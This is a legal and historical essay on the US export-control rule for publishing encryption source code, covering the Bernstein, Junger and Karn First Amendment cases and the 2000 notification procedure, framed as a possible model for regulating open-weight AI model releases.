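# The US Encryption Source Code Notification Rule as a Model for Open-Weight AI Releases

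## Export controls, published software and the exception for encryption

The encryption source code notification rule is part of US export control law. Since January 2000 it has let anyone in the country publish the source code of strong encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, without an export license. In exchange, publishers at first had to email the government the code's web address or a copy. The rule followed lawsuits by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger over whether publishing code is protected speech. It is now section 742.15(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the EAR, limited the email requirement to code that uses non-standard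 cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognized standards body has adopted.

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. Could the United States lawfully put a similar duty to notify the government on people who publish model weights, given export control law, the First Amendment and AI proposals as of December 2026? What would the government gain from the notices?

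### Source code, object code and model weights

Source code is a program as people write and read it. A toy cipher in the programming language C fits on one line:

`int scramble(int m, int k) { return m ^ k; }`

The function takes a message number `m` and a secret key `k`, writes both in binary, and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. A message of 5 with a key of 3 comes out as 6. Running 6 through the function with the same key gives back 5. A programmer can read the line, learn the method from it and change it.

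A processor cannot run that text until a compiler translates it into object code, which the University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes as a sequence of machine-readable instructions. On an ordinary Linux PC, the line above can become five bytes, `89 F8 31 F0 C3`. These bytes implement the same cipher, but very few people could recognize it.

Model weights are different again, because they are numbers produced by training. A simple spam filter could count the exclamation marks and the uses of the word "free" in an email, multiply each count by a number, and flag the email if the total passes 1. If training on old emails produces the numbers 0.7 for "free" and 0.2 for exclamation marks, those are the filter's weights. Changing them changes which emails the same program flags. A large language model has billions of weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone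 can download and run. The spam filter would be open-weight if a file containing `0.7, 0.2` were on a public web page.

Model weights differ from source code because no programmer typed them and a person learns little by reading them. They are not object code either, since a separate program, rather than the weights themselves, gives the processor its instructions. The distinction matters because the EAR attach different consequences to source code, object code and "technology", the regulations' word for information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

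### What counts as an export

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts any shipment or transmission out of the United States as an export, in any manner, including by email. It also treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release can be a visual inspection that reveals controlled source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of that code with them.

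According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, the term "foreign person" excludes US citizens, green-card holders, and refugees and asylum holders with protected status. It includes tourists, students and visiting researchers. A laboratory in Ohio that shows controlled source code to a doctoral student from India has therefore exported the code to India, and it needs a license if sending the code there would need one. The laboratory could let the same student use the compiled program without a license, because deemed exports cover source code "but not object code".

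Export has its own definition for encryption software. Under BIS's *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, a person exports encryption software by making it available online to people outside the United States, unless that person takes adequate precautions to prevent unauthorized transfer. This counts as an export even if nobody abroad downloads the software. For one group of commercial encryption products, BIS lists what the precautions must include: the server checks that the requesting address does not belong to a foreign government, the recipient gets a warning that export controls apply, and the recipient confirms that the software is not for government use. An ordinary public website does none of this, so posting encryption code on one is an export.

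The rules are looser for people already in the country. Harvard CfA's *Export Compliance FAQ*, an astrophysics center's copy of older BIS guidance, explains that there is no deemed-export rule for giving encryption source code to foreign nationals in the United States. The present section 734.17 takes the same approach, covering transfers abroad and, within the country, only transfers to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country. Encryption *technology*, as opposed to code, stays under the deemed-export rule. A professor could thus hand a cipher's source code to a class of foreign students without exporting it, but would export it by putting the same file on the course website. The control applied to online publication, which is also how developers release open-weight models.

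### Being subject to the EAR and needing a license

The EAR apply to an export only if the item is "subject to the EAR". BIS includes every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is, apart from a list of exclusions. BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* defines "items" as commodities, software and technology. A desk lamp made in Michigan is subject to the EAR, but its maker does not necessarily need a license to sell it in France. BIS warns that being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean an item needs a license, which is required only where another part of the regulations says so.

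Whether one does depends largely on the item's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a five-character code for an entry on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. BIS's *Classify your item* explains that the first character is a digit for the broad category, the second is a letter for the product group, and the last three identify the entry. Each entry describes the item and lists the reasons for controlling it and any exceptions from the license requirement. The International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)* gives the example of 0A979, which covers police helmets and shields. Items that no entry covers, like the lamp, are labeled EAR99 and can go to most places without a license, though not to embargoed countries or prohibited users.

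Controlled encryption software falls under entry 5D002, where 5 is the category that contains information security and D stands for software. BIS wrote entry 4E091 for certain AI model weights, and the E means that it classified them as technology rather than software.

BIS's *§ 742.15 Encryption items* requires a license to send software classified under 5D002 to every destination except Canada. Exporters send most encryption products under a standing permission called License Exception ENC, but they are still subject to the EAR's classification requests, reports and conditions. Someone whose item is not subject to the EAR has no obligations under the regulations, as BIS says at the start of its rules on scope.

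This difference determines whether BIS can require notice. If published files fall wholly outside the EAR, BIS cannot attach any condition to them, even one as light as sending an email, so it must keep the files subject to the EAR before it can impose a notice duty.

### The exclusion for published software

Nearly all software falls outside BIS's control once it is published. Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes published information and software from the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the online text of the rule as it stood in August 2026, defines unclassified technology or software as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website qualifies, as does placing it in an open library or distributing it without limit at a conference that the interested public can attend. It can also be sold, as long as anyone who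 wants to buy it may do so. The exclusion also covers an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to a foreign journal's editors with the intention that it become public if they accept it.

Suppose an engineer writes a program for designing a laser covered by the Commerce Control List, and the program has its own ECCN. If the engineer sells it to a single customer in Shanghai under a confidentiality agreement, the sale may well need a license. If the engineer instead puts it on a public website where anyone, including the customer in Shanghai, can copy it and pass it on, it is published, and the EAR no longer apply to it. The engineer does not need permission or have to notify anyone.

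That result is odd if the only aim is to keep useful software from foreign rivals, and it shows how much weight the regulations give to openness. But BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* points out that a new product with encryption functions does not become publicly available merely because it contains or calls on open-source code. The company that makes it has to evaluate the whole product afresh.

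The exclusion is also a choice that BIS can revisit, within whatever limits Congress and the Constitution set. BIS states that its rules on scope describe how far it has exercised its legal authority, not how far that authority extends.

### Why encryption stayed under control

Encryption software is the main exception. Under section 734.7(b), published software classified as 5D002 remains subject to the EAR unless it meets the terms of section 742.15(b). The older wording, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), was blunter. It excluded publicly available technology and software from the EAR "except software controlled for EI reasons under ECCN 5D002", where EI stands for encryption items.

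Encryption is an exception because it was once controlled as a weapon. Until late 1996 the State Department regulated it under Category XIII of the United States Munitions List, although by then banks, companies and private citizens were using it too. In a memorandum of November 15, 1996, which appears in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), President Bill Clinton argued that the government must keep controlling encryption exports but that the Commerce Department could do so. He cited the spread of encryption for protecting private data and the value of the market to the US economy. The Commerce Department carried out the transfer with an interim rule published in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30.

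The move created a legal difficulty because encryption software on the Commerce list would ordinarily have qualified for the exclusion for published software, and anyone could have freed a program from control by posting it. In an executive order of the same November day, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), usually cited as Executive Order 13026, Clinton directed that the government must control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value. For that reason, officials were not to treat it as "technology" under the EAR. The order put encryption software on the same footing as encryption hardware by controlling it for what it could do when run.

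Clinton also addressed the most obvious practical objection, that foreigners could get equally good encryption elsewhere. The export control statute of the time had provisions on foreign availability, but his order made them inapplicable to encryption. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign supply but did not have to. Clinton stated in the order that exports could do harm even where comparable products were sold abroad, and that the government could not argue the facts in public or in court without exposing classified information. Because nobody outside the government could test that claim of harm, the order is better evidence of what the administration had decided than of any danger from published code.

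BIS still relies on the functional argument. In the opening of section 742.15, it still cites the order and writes that it controls encryption software for its capacity to encrypt "and not because of any informational or theoretical value" the software may convey. BIS gives this as the reason for treating encryption software differently from other software. The wording has barely changed in more than two decades. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 742.15 Encryption items* (2003) referred to the capacity to encrypt information "on a computer system", a phrase BIS has since dropped.

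The argument is easiest to accept for object code. A reader learns almost nothing from the five bytes of the toy cipher, which are useful only when run. Source code is a harder case because a cryptographer reads it to learn how a method works, and a compiler turns the same text into a working tool. An official who restricts source code for its function also restricts the explanation, whatever the stated motive. Bernstein and Junger based their lawsuits on this dual use.

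In a note to section 734.3, BIS states that a printed book setting out encryption source code is not itself subject to the EAR, while the same code in electronic form, "e.g., computer diskette or CD ROM", remains subject to them. The distinction makes some sense on the functional theory, because printed code cannot run, but it is only a difference in how much work a reader must do to get a running program. Source code on a disk must be compiled, and code in a book must first be scanned or retyped, which was not much work even in 1996. The note remains in the regulations, although the notification rule has removed most of its practical effect for code published online.

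BIS has since used similar reasoning for one other kind of file. Under section 734.7(c), software and technology for producing certain firearms remain subject to the EAR when someone posts them on the internet in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. A written description of how to make the same part would not meet that test. In August 2026, encryption and machine-ready firearm files were the only exceptions in section 734.7, and neither exception mentioned model weights.

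## The Bernstein, Junger and Karn lawsuits

In 1995 and 1996 three Americans sued the government over its controls on encryption source code. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish a cipher he had designed. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Philip Karn, an engineer, wanted to export a floppy disk of code that anyone could already export on paper. All three relied on the First Amendment, and the courts ruled differently in each case.

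Bernstein and Junger argued that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a government rule or order that stops speech before it happens. American courts are much more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties imposed after publication. Their challenges therefore depended heavily on whether judges saw source code as speech and an export license as permission to speak.

### Bernstein and the Snuffle program

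At the University of California, Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. It used a one-way hash function, which turns an input into a fixed-size output that nobody can practically work backward from. Hash functions have many uses unrelated to secrecy, such as checking a file for errors, and the State Department's export rules did not cover them. Bernstein thought it absurd to control ciphers but not hash functions, because a programmer can easily turn a hash function into a cipher. In the one-line toy cipher described earlier, the programmer would feed a secret key and a changing value to the hash function, use the output as the next `k`, and repeat this for each character of the message. A recipient with the same key can produce the same `k` values and decrypt the message.

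In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) described three things Bernstein had written. One was an academic paper with analysis and equations. Another was source code in C, which ran to fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so nobody could encrypt anything with it without adding one and compiling the result. He later wrote English instructions that restated the code almost word for word.

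Brockmeier (2003) recounts in *Bernstein wins, sort of* that in June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could post the code to an internet discussion group on cryptography. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons, and that he needed a license for the paper, the code and the instructions. Years of letters failed to settle what he could do, and he sued in February 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Four months later the department conceded that the ITAR did not restrict the paper, but maintained that they restricted the code and the instructions, which were written in ordinary English.

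Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein three times. On April 15, 1996, she refused to dismiss the case and held that source code is speech. No judge had held this before, according to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online summary of the litigation. Brockmeier quotes her finding of "no meaningful difference" between a high-level programming language and German or French. EFF (1996) welcomed the ruling because it let Bernstein argue that the ITAR were a prior restraint. Patel agreed on December 9, 1996, finding that the licensing system lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

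By then President Clinton had ordered that control of civilian encryption exports move to the Commerce Department, so the rules Patel had struck down were about to stop applying to Snuffle. Bernstein added the Commerce Department to the lawsuit. On August 25, 1997, Patel held that the department's encryption regulations were also unconstitutional, because they treated encryption software differently from other software. The EAR did not control other published software, but Clinton's order had required them to control encryption software even if it was published.

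Patel also issued an injunction that barred the government from enforcing the regulations against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. The Department of Justice's press release *Judge Stays Order in Encryption Case* (August 29, 1997) announced that she had suspended her decision until September 8 and would then limit its effect to Bernstein and his program. EFF expected him to be free to post Snuffle after that date, but on September 9 Patel suspended the injunction until the appeal was over.

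### Why the appeals panel found a prior restraint

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. On May 6, 1999, a three-judge panel upheld Patel's ruling 2–1 (176 F.3d 1132). Fletcher wrote the majority opinion.

Bernstein had brought a facial challenge, meaning that he attacked the regulations as written without first applying for a Commerce license and being refused. The Supreme Court had allowed such challenges in *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a case about permits for newspaper racks on city streets, but only under two conditions. Officials must have substantial power to suppress speech they dislike, and the licensing scheme must have a "close enough nexus to expression" to create a real risk of censorship.

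The panel readily found that the first condition was met. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and they had no more specific guidance. Fletcher called this "little better than no constraint at all". The government promised that officials would not discriminate on the basis of content, but she found the promise irrelevant because, under *Lakewood*, a speaker does not have to trust that a licensing official will act in good faith.

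The second condition required the panel to decide whether source code is expression. Fletcher drew on statements by computer scientists, including Harold Abelson of MIT, who distinguished knowing what a square root is from knowing how to find one. One ancient method is to guess, average the guess with the number divided by the guess, and repeat. For the square root of 10, a first guess of 3 leads to 3.167 and then to 3.1623, correct to four decimal places. Abelson wrote this procedure in the programming language Lisp, which lets another programmer read each step exactly and also run it. Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. The government had put nothing in the record to rebut this.

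The government argued instead that source code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a computer without conveying anything to a person. It said it was regulating only that function, as Clinton's order had directed, and that the First Amendment was therefore not involved. Fletcher answered that source code cannot control a computer until someone compiles it, and that programmers write it partly for other people to read. She added that if "one drop" of function were enough to remove protection, the government could license ordinary speech as soon as computers responded to spoken commands. Her second answer is better, because computers now do respond to speech and nobody thinks speech has lost its protection as a result. The first rests a constitutional distinction on compiling, which can take only a few keystrokes once a program is finished.

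Fletcher also rejected a comparison with laws that apply to everyone. An official could punish a newspaper by withholding a building permit for a new printing plant, but such chances are rare, whereas export officials regularly reviewed cryptographers' work. As evidence that people were already censoring themselves, she quoted a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had reason to suppress public complaints because they were at the mercy of the regulators.

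After allowing the challenge, the panel considered whether the licensing system had enough safeguards to be constitutional. It applied the tests from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Any restraint must last only for a brief, specified time, a court must be able to review it promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove that suppression is justified.

The EAR failed the first test because they did not limit how long a final decision could take. Officials had to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but no time limit applied after a referral. An applicant who was refused could appeal within the Commerce Department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". The EAR failed the second test because they barred courts from reviewing the final decision. The panel therefore did not need to decide whether the third test applied.

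Each defect arises because an official can refuse permission or delay it. A duty to email the government on publication, without waiting for an answer, gives no official that power. The panel did not have to decide whether the government can compel the email at all.

The panel also did not test the strongest justification for a license requirement, that publication would directly and immediately imperil national security. Courts may accept a prior restraint on that ground. Fletcher cited the standard from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which two justices required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The government did not argue that encryption source code met that standard.

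### What the panel left open, and how its judges disagreed

Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive. She did not decide whether the regulations targeted the content of speech, a finding that would have made them much harder to defend. She also gave no opinion on object code. Snuffle did not involve any, and nobody had submitted evidence that cryptographers used object code to express ideas.

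Patel's order stopped the government from applying the EAR to Bernstein's publication of encryption software and "related devices and technology", and the government asked the panel to narrow it. The panel agreed that the rules for hardware, software and technology could in concept be separated, and it assumed that the Commerce Department would have wanted to keep its controls on object code even if it lost those on source code. But separating them would have meant rewriting definitions line by line, which the panel considered the executive's job, so it upheld the whole order. If the decision had taken effect, Bernstein could have published object code as well, although no judge had found that object code was speech.

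Judge Myron Bright joined the majority, accepting that programmers communicate in source code, but he also agreed with the dissenter that the First Amendment does not protect the code's function of controlling computers. He suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that source code is mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. Academics like Bernstein sometimes use it to express ideas, he wrote, but most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code. He therefore saw exporting it as conduct rather than speech. He also pointed out that the EAR covered encryption hardware and software but not printed articles, which suggested to him that the rules targeted function. Nelson would have lifted the injunction but let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied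 to his own work.

Nelson was probably right about most users. A bank that downloads an encryption library wants it to work, and few of the bank's customers will ever see the code. But the majority had the stronger argument on the evidence in the case, which concerned how cryptographers use source code and which the government had not contested. The disagreement matters beyond Snuffle because Fletcher considered what code means to those who write and study it, while Nelson considered why most people want a copy.

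### How the Bernstein case ended

Fletcher's opinion soon lost its legal force. The government asked for a rehearing on June 21, 1999, and on September 30 Chief Judge Procter Hug (1999) announced in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* that a majority of the court's eligible active judges had voted to rehear the case en banc, before a larger group of judges. The same order withdrew the panel's opinion. In *Statement on the Bernstein decision*, law professor Michael Froomkin (1999) had called the ruling a major victory for the First Amendment, but he then added a warning that the opinion was "NOT law at this time".

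Froomkin gives December 16, 1999, as the date set for the new argument, but the government changed its regulations before any rehearing took place. On April 11, 2000, the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel. Fletcher's opinion was never reinstated, so it binds no court, though lawyers can still use its reasoning and a judge may find it persuasive.

In January 2000, Bernstein's lawyers wrote to the government, objecting that the new rule would require him to notify both the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency when he published code electronically. Publishing the same code on paper required no notice. He later filed an amended complaint against the new regulations, which brought a challenge to the notification duty itself before Patel.

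She never ruled on whether that duty was constitutional. At a hearing on October 18, 2002, the government said it would not enforce several parts of the regulations, according to Bernstein's account, which McCullagh (2002) circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, reports that the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, assured the court that officials did not want an email every time researchers working together at a conference changed an algorithm. He also said that licenses were not required for commercial book publishers or for people who published in assembly language, a readable notation for a processor's instructions.

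Bernstein's case ended in a dismissal, although some accounts say it was settled. According to the Clearinghouse, Patel granted the government summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on July 8, 2003, because Bernstein lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show that the challenged rule has injured them or credibly threatens to. The Clearinghouse lists the government as the winner and records no relief for Bernstein. Brockmeier dates the ruling to July 28 and adds that Patel dismissed the remaining claims, against the State Department, in October. McCullagh (2003) reported the final dismissal on October 15.

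The idea of a settlement may come from the government's assurances. According to Bernstein's press release, Patel cited Coppolino's "repeated assurances" that the rules did not prohibit Bernstein's activities, and wrote that Bernstein could return if he faced "a concrete threat of enforcement". Coppolino was telling the court, as a lawyer, how officials read and would apply the rules. His statements gave Bernstein some practical protection, but they did not change the text of the regulations for anyone else.

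### Junger v. Daley

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland. He wanted to post encryption source code he had written to show students how computers work, and posting it online counted as an export. He sued in August 1996, according to *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*, a statement by the ACLU, whose Ohio branch represented him.

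In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) described how BIS, then named the Bureau of Export Administration, responded when Junger asked for an official classification of his work. In July 1997 it told him that four of his five programs fell under 5D002, the entry for controlled encryption software. He could export the first chapter of his textbook in print without a license, although it contained encryption code. An electronic copy would need a license if it included any 5D002 software. Junger never applied for one and, like Bernstein, challenged the regulations on their face.

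Junger lost in the district court in July 1998. Judge James Gwin held that encryption source code is "inherently functional" and that people export it overwhelmingly to transfer a function rather than to communicate ideas. According to Samson's summary, Gwin found the regulations content-neutral because they burdened encryption software regardless of the views it expressed. He also found that they served national security and left academics free to discuss the subject in print. Nelson relied on this ruling in his dissent in Bernstein's case the following year.

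The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, unanimously reversed Gwin on April 4, 2000 (209 F.3d 481). Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. He reasoned that programmers use code in the same way, and that the First Amendment protects it even though it also has a practical function. His wording was broader than Fletcher's, because he referred to "computer source code" in general, while she had limited her conclusion to encryption source code as cryptographers use it.

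Gwin had treated the code's function as a reason to deny it protection, but Martin held that a court should consider function later, when weighing the government's interest in regulating the code. He described the test as intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction can stand if, among other things, it furthers "an important or substantial governmental interest". The government must also show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule will reduce them directly and materially.

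If the government restricted a program that unlocks a particular kind of safe, Martin's approach would let it point to the burglaries the program makes possible, which it could not do for an essay about locks. The government would then have to show that the burglaries were a real danger and that restricting the program would prevent some of them. Showing that the restriction would prevent burglaries might be difficult if the same program were on sale abroad.

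Martin acknowledged that national security can outweigh free speech, but he found that the record did not settle whether it did in this case. The Sixth Circuit also did not rule on the old licensing rules, because BIS had replaced them in January 2000, a month after the judges heard argument. It told the district court to decide whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to the new rules.

Martin's opinion, unlike Fletcher's, remains in force, so federal district courts in those four states must accept that the First Amendment protects source code. The opinion is not authority for the claim that export licensing of code is unconstitutional, because the Sixth Circuit did not reach that question. The court also did not address whether object code is speech. Fletcher faulted the way the government made licensing decisions and did not need to measure the danger of encryption. That danger is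 central to Martin's test, and a government with good evidence of it could win.

### Karn and the disk

Of the three cases, Karn's was decided first and went worst for the plaintiff. Judge Charles Richey (1996) decided *Karn v. US Dept. of State* in Washington on March 22, 1996, three weeks before Patel first held that source code was speech.

The dispute began with Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption algorithms in its fifth part. In February 1994 Karn asked the State Department whether its rules covered the book, and the department said they did not. A week after that answer, he submitted a disk containing the code printed in the book. The department classified the disk as a "defense article" under the munitions list. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued in September 1995.

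Richey first held that he could not review the classification. The Arms Export Control Act bars courts from reviewing the designation of items as defense articles, and he read this as covering both the general list and the decision that a particular disk fell within it. Otherwise, he reasoned, every disappointed exporter could go to court. But Congress had not barred constitutional claims, so he considered the First Amendment.

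In Karn, Judge Richey assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment protected the code on the disk and the programmer's comments, which are notes for human readers that a computer ignores. In a footnote he declined to say whether code without comments would qualify, and remarked that source code is "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". His view of source code was closer to Nelson's and Gwin's than to Patel's.

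Richey then chose the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which is more lenient than the one for prior restraints. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. Under the test, the government may restrict expression if it has the constitutional power to act, the restriction furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the burden on speech is no greater than that interest requires. Karn objected that the test was meant for conduct and that his disk was pure speech. Richey replied that the choice of test depends on the government's reason for regulating. The government's stated reason was to stop foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages, which had nothing to do with any idea on the disk.

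Karn's best practical argument was that the restriction achieved nothing. Foreigners could already get the algorithms from the internet and other sources, and he said the National Security Agency could break some of them. Richey refused to examine this argument. He wrote that the President had decided that the spread of encryption products would harm the country, and that "the Court will not scrutinize the President's foreign policy decision". He added that without the controls, more of these products would be available to foreign intelligence services.

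Richey also found it rational to control the disk but not the book. Karn had conceded that encrypting with the printed code took more time and effort than using the disk. That was enough to defeat this claim, since the government needed only a reasonable basis for the distinction. Richey did not consider whether the extra effort would delay a foreign intelligence service.

Richey and Martin both drew their tests from *O'Brien*, but Richey accepted the government's account of the danger, while Martin required the government to demonstrate it. Martin did not say how much deference national security officials should receive when they tried to do so. A government would find it much easier to defend a rule on published code before a judge who followed Richey.

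Richey's decision carries little weight as precedent. It comes from a single district judge, and the D.C. Circuit sent the case back in an unpublished order, *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997), after control of civilian encryption had moved to the Commerce Department. Karn applied for a license under the new regulations, and BIS wrote to him that it intended to refuse. In December 1997 his lawyer, Thomas Cooper (1997), asked the agency to issue the denial "forthwith", presumably to get a final decision he could challenge. The dispute returned to the district court, where the government again asked the court to defer to the President's judgment.

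### Did the lawsuits produce the January 2000 rule?

People often credit these cases, especially Bernstein's, with forcing the government to free published encryption code. The order of events gives this some support, but Congress and industry were also pressuring the government during those years.

| Date | Courts | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| March to April 1996 | Karn loses; Patel holds that source code is speech | Members of Congress are proposing to relax the controls |
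| November 1996 | | Clinton orders the move to the Commerce Department |
| December 1996 | Patel rules against the ITAR | Commerce Department issues its encryption rules |
| August 1997 | Patel rules against the EAR | |
| July 1998 | Junger loses in the district court | |
| September 1998 | | White House announces a partial relaxation for commercial products |
| February 1999 | | House members reintroduce a bill to free most encryption exports |
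| May 6, 1999 | Ninth Circuit panel rules for Bernstein | |
| September 16, 1999 | | White House announces a much wider relaxation |
| September 30, 1999 | Ninth Circuit withdraws the panel's opinion | |
| January 14, 2000 | | BIS publishes the new rule |
| April 2000 | Junger wins his appeal; Ninth Circuit sends Bernstein's case back | |

The Sixth Circuit's decision for Junger cannot have caused the rule, because it came almost three months later. When BIS wrote the rule, the government had beaten Junger in the district court and won the only constitutional ruling in Karn's case. If a court decision pushed the government to act, it was almost certainly one of the rulings in Bernstein's case.

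The timing fits that possibility. The White House made its September announcement four months after the panel ruled, while the government's request for a rehearing was still pending. Officials had a strong reason to avoid losing before the larger group of judges, because that ruling would have bound every federal district court in the western states, including those that covered Silicon Valley. The new rule appeared about a month after the date set for the new argument, and the Ninth Circuit never had to decide the case.

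But the government had started to relax the controls before the panel ruled. Software companies had complained for years that they could not sell the strong encryption abroad that their foreign competitors offered, and the White House gave them part of what they wanted in September 1998. More than half of the House cosponsored the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, which members reintroduced in February 1999. The September 1999 announcement let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a technical review. Commercial and political pressure is enough to explain that change without Bernstein's lawsuit.

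The earlier transfer of encryption to the Commerce Department raises the same difficulty. A 2002 government brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, points out that the President announced the move three weeks before Patel's December 1996 ruling, and that the new rules kept largely the same licensing policy. The government had an interest in denying that Bernstein had forced the move, but its dates are correct. The December ruling therefore cannot have caused the transfer, though the lawsuit may have, because Patel had already held in April that source code was speech.

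The lawsuits explain the 2000 rule's provision for publicly available source code more convincingly than they explain the whole liberalization. A company that sells encryption products mainly needs permission to sell them, so a provision for code that anyone can download does less for it. The provision did meet the central complaint of Bernstein and Junger, who wanted to publish code without asking permission, and it removed the license requirement that Fletcher had found unconstitutional. But programmers who shared code freely wanted the same change, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause of the provision. Determining how much they mattered would require internal records from the White House, the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency on why officials chose to treat published source code separately.

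## How the notification rule worked from 2000

The notification rule took effect on January 14, 2000, the day it appeared in the Federal Register (65 FR 2492). It was a small part of *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called. Most of that document concerned companies that sold encryption products. Under the policy the White House had announced in September 1999, the government would review those products before sale, receive reports after export, and keep a check on sales of strong encryption to foreign governments. Someone who published source code for anyone to download only had to tell the government where the code was or send it a copy.

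BIS wrote that the rule was partly meant to take account of open-source development, in which programmers publish code for others to use and change. BIS did not mention Bernstein or Junger in its explanation of the rule, but it had good reason to leave them out because it was still facing both in court.

BIS also skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect, relying on an exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. It accepted comments for the next four months and issued a final version in October.

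### Which code qualified

BIS put the provision in section 740.13(e) of the EAR, as part of License Exception TSU ("Technology and Software Unrestricted"). Like License Exception ENC, which covers most commercial encryption, TSU lets exporters who meet its terms export without applying for a license. Published encryption code therefore remained subject to the EAR, but its publisher no longer needed a license.

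The exception covered source code classified under 5D002 that was public by the standard that would put any other software outside the EAR. Posting the code on a website counted as making it public. According to the official *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000), so did posting it to an internet newsgroup or handing it out at an open session of an international standards body.

TSU also did not cover code if its publisher had an express agreement to collect a fee or royalty on products that others developed from it. For example, a company that posted its code and charged phone makers a dollar for each handset that used it would not qualify. Holding a copyright or patent did not count as such an agreement, so a programmer who posted a cipher for free use could keep the copyright and still qualify.

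A company that charged royalties on its published source code did not need a license either. The January 2000 rule let it export the code under License Exception ENC without review, after sending the same notice required for royalty-free code. The main difference was that the company later had to report the name and address of any foreign manufacturer that used the code in a product for sale, along with some technical information about the product.

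### What the publisher sent, and to whom

The publisher had to give BIS written notice of the code's internet address, or a copy of the code, "by the time of export". The deadline was the moment the code went online, because posting encryption code online counts as exporting it. The publisher could therefore send the email and upload the file at the same time, which *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* called "concurrent notification".

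A copy went to the ENC Encryption Request Coordinator, at an address in Fort Meade, Maryland. The title does not name an agency, but Fort Meade is the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. Later versions of the rule gave the coordinator an NSA email address. Bernstein's lawyers objected to this second recipient, among other things.

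BIS later published step-by-step instructions, *Notification Requirements for "Publicly Available" Encryption Source Code*, for use with its *Encryption Export and Reexport Controls Revisions* (2004). The notice was an email with the subject line "TSU NOTIFICATION". It named the person submitting the notice, the person or company exporting the code, a contact with a phone or fax number, the product, and the classification 5D002, and ended with the code's web address or the code itself. If the code was too large to attach, the publisher could fax it or mail it on a disk.

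The form had no questions about how the encryption worked, how long its keys were, or who was likely to use it. An official who wanted to know any of that had to open the link and read the code. But a company seeking approval for a commercial product had to answer a technical questionnaire.

The timing differed even more. Under the January rule, a company could ship a new commercial product to private customers abroad 30 days after BIS received its complete request for a review, unless BIS told it otherwise. BIS (2002) told exporters of source code that they could export immediately after sending a notice, and that it would not officially respond unless it had questions. The rule gave officials no chance to approve or refuse publication, and they could learn of it only as it happened. This removed the open-ended delay that Fletcher had condemned in the licensing system.

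### The terms that made the rule usable

If the rule had only required an email, people still could not have published freely, because other parts of the EAR applied to the code. In 2000 exporters could not knowingly send encryption source code to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Anyone who posts a file on a public website can guess that somebody in one of those countries may download it.

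BIS dealt with this by stating that posting code where anyone could download it would not establish "knowledge" of a prohibited export. Nor would it count as a "red flag", the regulations' term for a warning sign that obliges an exporter to ask more questions about a customer. The prohibition still covered direct transfers. According to *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers*, a programmer needed a license to email the code to a national of a banned country who was located there. If the same person downloaded the file from the programmer's website, the programmer would not be in breach.

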